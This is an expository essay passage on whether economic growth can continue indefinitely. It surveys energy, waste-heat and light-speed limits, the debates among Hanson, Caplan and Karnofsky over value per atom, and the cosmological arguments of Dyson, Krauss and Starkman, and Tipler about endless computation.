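Steady exponential growth can go on for much longer. Holden Karnofsky estimated how much longer in *This Can't Go On*. If the world economy grows by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it becomes about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large. Karnofsky's high-end estimate for the number of atoms in the Milky Way is 5.4 × 10⁶⁹, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. The calculation is generous because nobody could reach most of the galaxy in that time.

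If energy use grew along with the economy, the limits would come much sooner. The physicist Tom Murphy assumed growth of 2.3 percent a year, which multiplies energy use by ten each century. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, by his figures, people would need the sun's entire output within about 1,350 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. Fusion would not change this, because after 1,400 years any energy source would have to produce more power than the sun.

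On Earth, heat sets an even earlier limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can shed only by radiating it into space. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly a six-thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. If energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, it would equal that sunlight in about 380 years. Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now, which would raise its absolute temperature by about 19 percent and its average surface temperature from 15°C to nearly 70°C.

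*Murphy on Growth Limits*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes an argument between Murphy and an economics professor. They quickly agreed that energy use on Earth must stop rising within centuries, but not that economic growth must stop too. *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) builds the same limit into a model of economic growth. In the model, growth lasts only if people deal with the waste heat, which they could do by using energy more efficiently or moving industry into space.

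### The light-speed limit

Moving into space adds resources, but not at a constant percentage rate. Suppose a civilisation expands in all directions at the speed of light. After t years it has reached a sphere with a radius of t light-years, whose volume is proportional to t³. The relative growth rate of the volume is 3t²/t³, or 3/t, which is 3 percent a year after 100 years, 2 percent after 150 and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

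A sphere of that radius contains tens of thousands of stars, so the civilisation still has resources in year 150. But from then on, an economy growing at 2 percent a year grows faster than its supply of matter, so it has to produce more from each kilogram every year. Any constant growth rate above zero eventually leads to the same problem. At 0.1 percent a year, it begins after 3,000 years.

The number of stars within reach would grow more slowly than the formula implies, because stars are unevenly spread and the Milky Way is a fairly thin disc. Once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, that number grows only with the square of time, at a rate of about 2/t. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) conclude that growth with the cube of time is the most any expansion could achieve, and that economic growth must therefore become slower than exponential in the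 very long run.

### Can value grow without more matter?

That conclusion requires a limit on how much value people can get from a given amount of matter. In a post for Econlib (2009), the economist Bryan Caplan denied that scarce atoms are an obstacle, writing that "economics is about value, not matter." He argued that everyone could rule a simulated utopia if people accept virtual goods as a substitute for real ones. Noah Smith made a similar point in Noahpinion (2012), using the example of virtual apples that taste as good as real ones and take much less energy to produce. In *How long can we sustain economic growth?* (2024), Smith added that growth often means using fewer resources than before.

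Growth does not always need more material. Software and medicine, for example, have become far more valuable without becoming heavier. These examples do not show that such growth can continue forever.

Murphy objected that some people will always want real flowers, and that growth must stop if any small but necessary part of the economy cannot grow. According to Expected Optimism (2012), Hanson answered with a mathematical argument that an economy can keep growing while one input stays fixed, as long as another input grows. That is true unless the fixed input is a bottleneck of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe. Hanson also expects exponential growth to end, but because of "diminishing returns to everything", not energy alone.

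In *Limits To Growth*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied to Caplan by asking how good life would have to become. If the world economy doubled every 15 years for 10,000 years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰. With 10⁷⁰ atoms in the galaxy, each atom would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's living standard, or one person living 10¹⁴⁰ times better.

Hanson tested the second possibility with a gamble. Suppose someone at subsistence level has to choose between a certain twentyfold rise in living standard and a roll of 69 ten-sided dice. If every die shows a one, the prize is a living standard 10¹⁴⁰ times higher. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises more slowly than income, for example with its square root. With the square root, the certain rise makes life about 4.5 times as good. The prize makes it 10⁷⁰ times as good, so even a one in 10⁶⁹ chance of winning is worth more than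 twice as much as the certain rise. Someone with these preferences should therefore roll the dice. Hanson thinks no experience could be enjoyable enough for a real person to take that gamble.

Caplan responded in a second post for Econlib (2009) by imagining a universe with one inhabitant and a virtual reality machine in which that person is a god. Hanson asked whether the inhabitant would give up half of an ordinary income for an arbitrarily small chance to use the machine. If not, the machine's value to that person is finite. Hanson's reply is convincing because being able to have anything one can think of is different from placing infinite value on it.

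In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky tries to be as generous as possible about how much value an economy could produce. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world economy produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a year of such seconds. At 2 percent growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150 because he counted ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky asks why anyone would expect a trend a few centuries old to continue for so long, though he does not claim to have proved that such growth is impossible.

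Sandberg and Manheim show that even an enormous value per person would yield only a small annual return. They imagine converting the mass of the Milky Way into 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, ignoring their need for food and air. If each person produced $1 million a year for 100,000 years, the total would equal an annual return of 0.08 percent on everything humanity could invest today. If each instead produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the return would rise to 0.3 percent.

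Sandberg and Manheim argue that value per atom cannot grow without bound either, because anything that values an outcome is itself a physical system. A region of limited size and energy can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. One of them is the best, or ties for best, so improvement has to end. This argument is strong if known physics is right, but the ceiling is extremely high. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the space within reach in 100,000 years could store 10¹³⁴ bits, enough to write a number with 3 × 10¹³³ digits. Growth of 2 percent a year would take more than 10¹³⁵ years to produce a number that long.

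The much earlier limit, within about 10,000 years, therefore depends on psychology as well as physics. Hanson recognises this in *The Age of Em*, quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, where he writes that a million more years of recent growth seems impossible "at least for value gains of human-like psychologies". Designers might create minds with far stronger preferences, but counting those minds' intense wishes as economic growth would be very different from claiming that life will keep improving by 2 percent a year.

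### Endless thought on finite energy

A civilisation that stopped growing could still do an infinite amount of thinking if it lasted for ever, but it would have to do so with a finite supply of energy. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to do this in a universe that expands for ever at a slowing rate.

Going by Landauer's formula, thinking should take less energy at lower temperatures. If each thought uses half as much energy as the one before, infinitely many use only twice as much as the first. A civilisation could therefore make its energy last by getting colder as the universe cools. The mathematical condition, given in *Universe creation on a computer*, is that the total energy used stays finite while the sum of each amount of energy divided by the temperature at which it is used grows without limit.

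Cooling makes it harder to get rid of heat. Dyson assumed that a mind at temperature T thinks at a speed proportional to T and uses power proportional to T². At very low temperatures, it can radiate heat only in proportion to T³, so a mind that stayed awake as it cooled would eventually overheat. His solution was for the mind to hibernate for long periods, when it would stop thinking but continue to radiate heat. If it is awake for a fraction of the time proportional to T, the average heat it produces also falls as T³.

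Suppose the temperature falls as t⁻ᵖ, where t is time. The rate of thinking, averaged over waking and hibernation, falls as t⁻²ᵖ and the average power as t⁻³ᵖ. Total thought is infinite if p is at most 1/2, and total energy is finite if p is above 1/3. Both conditions hold at p = 0.4, where total thought eventually grows as t⁰·², so each doubling requires the universe to become 32 times older. Dyson therefore expected life to slow down for ever without ending, as *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* recounts.

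The mind cannot cool faster than its surroundings. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* points out that this limit does not obstruct Dyson's scheme if ordinary and dark matter dominate the universe, because the background radiation then cools as t⁻²ᐟ³, faster than the scheme requires.

An endless life also needs unlimited memory, because a computer with a fixed number of states must eventually repeat itself and could have only finitely many different thoughts, however long it ran. According to *Scientific Eschatology*, Dyson suggested storing information in the angles between objects such as stars. Angles vary continuously, and an expanding universe would provide ever more capacity.

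### Krauss and Starkman's objection

In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued that Dyson's plan would fail in any expanding universe. Hibernation requires an alarm clock, and each clock has some chance of failing during each sleep. Over infinitely many sleeps, it will almost certainly fail. A clock surrounded by warm radiation also needs a minimum amount of power to keep running.

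Krauss and Starkman's other objection is that a mind has to observe its surroundings and, because its memory is finite, erase old information to make room for new. Both activities release heat. They conclude that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations on finite energy, so a civilisation can choose between living in "high-powered luxury" for a while and gradually simplifying itself until it is no longer conscious.

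Dyson answered that the objections apply to digital computers. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that he could save the core of his argument by substituting analog computers, which work with continuous quantities instead of separate bits. On that view, the outcome depends on whether life is essentially digital or analog, which nobody knows. Dyson's reply leaves the plan mathematically possible in a universe whose expansion slows down.

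In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of our universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a constant energy of empty space. With such a constant, distant galaxies recede so fast that light sent from here can never reach them. Krauss and Starkman estimate that this happens beyond about 18 billion light-years. In a little over two trillion years, everything outside our local group of galaxy clusters would fade from view. The volume that a civilisation can reach would stop growing, so even the light-speed limit of t³ is too optimistic over very long periods.

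The horizon also gives off faint radiation, so the universe can never cool below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Dyson's scheme fails under this limit because it requires the temperature to fall for ever. At that minimum temperature, the energy in one kilogram of matter would be enough to erase about 4 × 10⁶⁹ bits. After that, the mind would need another kilogram, and its supply is finite. *The Beginning and the End* cites Dyson's later writing to support the point that his scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

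Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, used the same reasoning to set a limit on all future information processing. As *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) explains, they divided the energy that a civilisation could ever collect by the minimum energy needed to process a bit, which gave roughly 10¹²⁰ bits. They concluded that computing power could not keep doubling at its historical pace for more than 600 years, however far a civilisation spread. If a doubling takes 18 months, 600 years is 400 doublings, which multiply a quantity by about 10¹²⁰.

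All this assumes that the cosmological constant really is constant. If it faded away, the minimum temperature would disappear and Dyson's plan would become possible again, though the problems with clocks and memory would remain.

### Tipler's Omega Point

The physicist Frank Tipler looked for a way that infinite thought could occur in a universe that ends. In his scenario, the universe stops expanding and collapses in a "Big Crunch", whose final state he calls the Omega Point. The collapse takes a finite time, but according to Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, light could travel around the shrinking universe infinitely many times before the end. A clock that ticked once per trip would therefore tick infinitely many times.

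Unlike Dyson's plan, this one has an infinity point, because the total amount of computation becomes infinite on a finite date. The inhabitants would still experience endless time, as in Hutter's sped-up simulation. Lloyd's limit on computing speed does not rule out infinite computation, because the limit rises with energy and the collapse provides unlimited energy. Memory can also grow without limit, as long as no part of the universe loses contact with the rest. If horizons divided it into separate regions, Bekenstein's bound would reduce the universe's memory capacity to zero as it shrank.

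Such a collapse would be extraordinarily unlikely to happen by itself. Tipler, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography*, argues that intelligent life must therefore survive to steer it, since otherwise the known laws of physics would contradict one another near the end. This argument assumes that the universe will collapse. If it does not, the contradiction does not arise, and there is no collapse for life to steer.

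Tipler's scenario starts from a collapsing universe, but the expansion of our universe is accelerating, and a universe that expands ever faster does not collapse. It also surrounds every observer with the kind of horizon that the scenario has to avoid. The Omega Point shows that infinite computation in finite time is not self-contradictory, but it is not a guide to the future unless something reverses the expansion.

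### How much room is left

The limits that rule out an infinity point still leave room for enormous growth. In Solomonoff's model, a hundredfold increase in the research community requires computing power per dollar to grow 8,700-fold, or about 13 doublings. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter leaves room for 83 doublings of speed per kilogram. Engineers might get stuck long before then, but the cause would be the difficulty of building such machines, not a fundamental limit on computing.

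Energy would also allow more growth than the idea of a finite planet suggests. An economy thirty times as large as today's, using energy no more efficiently, would release heat equal to about half a percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. This heat alone would raise the average global temperature by about 0.4°C. At 30 percent growth a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, the economy would reach that size in 13 years. If industry moved into space and used the sun's whole output, growth at that rate could continue for more than a century.

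Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach the atom limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20 years. Explosive growth could therefore transform human affairs and end within a lifetime, with growth close to zero from then on.

These limits do not make such an explosion likely. A ceiling means the percentage growth rate must peak at some time, but it could already have peaked. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the world economy grew by about 6 percent a year in the mid-1960s and by about 3.5 percent in the 2010s. Physics allows either a much higher peak this century or a long decline from the 1960s peak.
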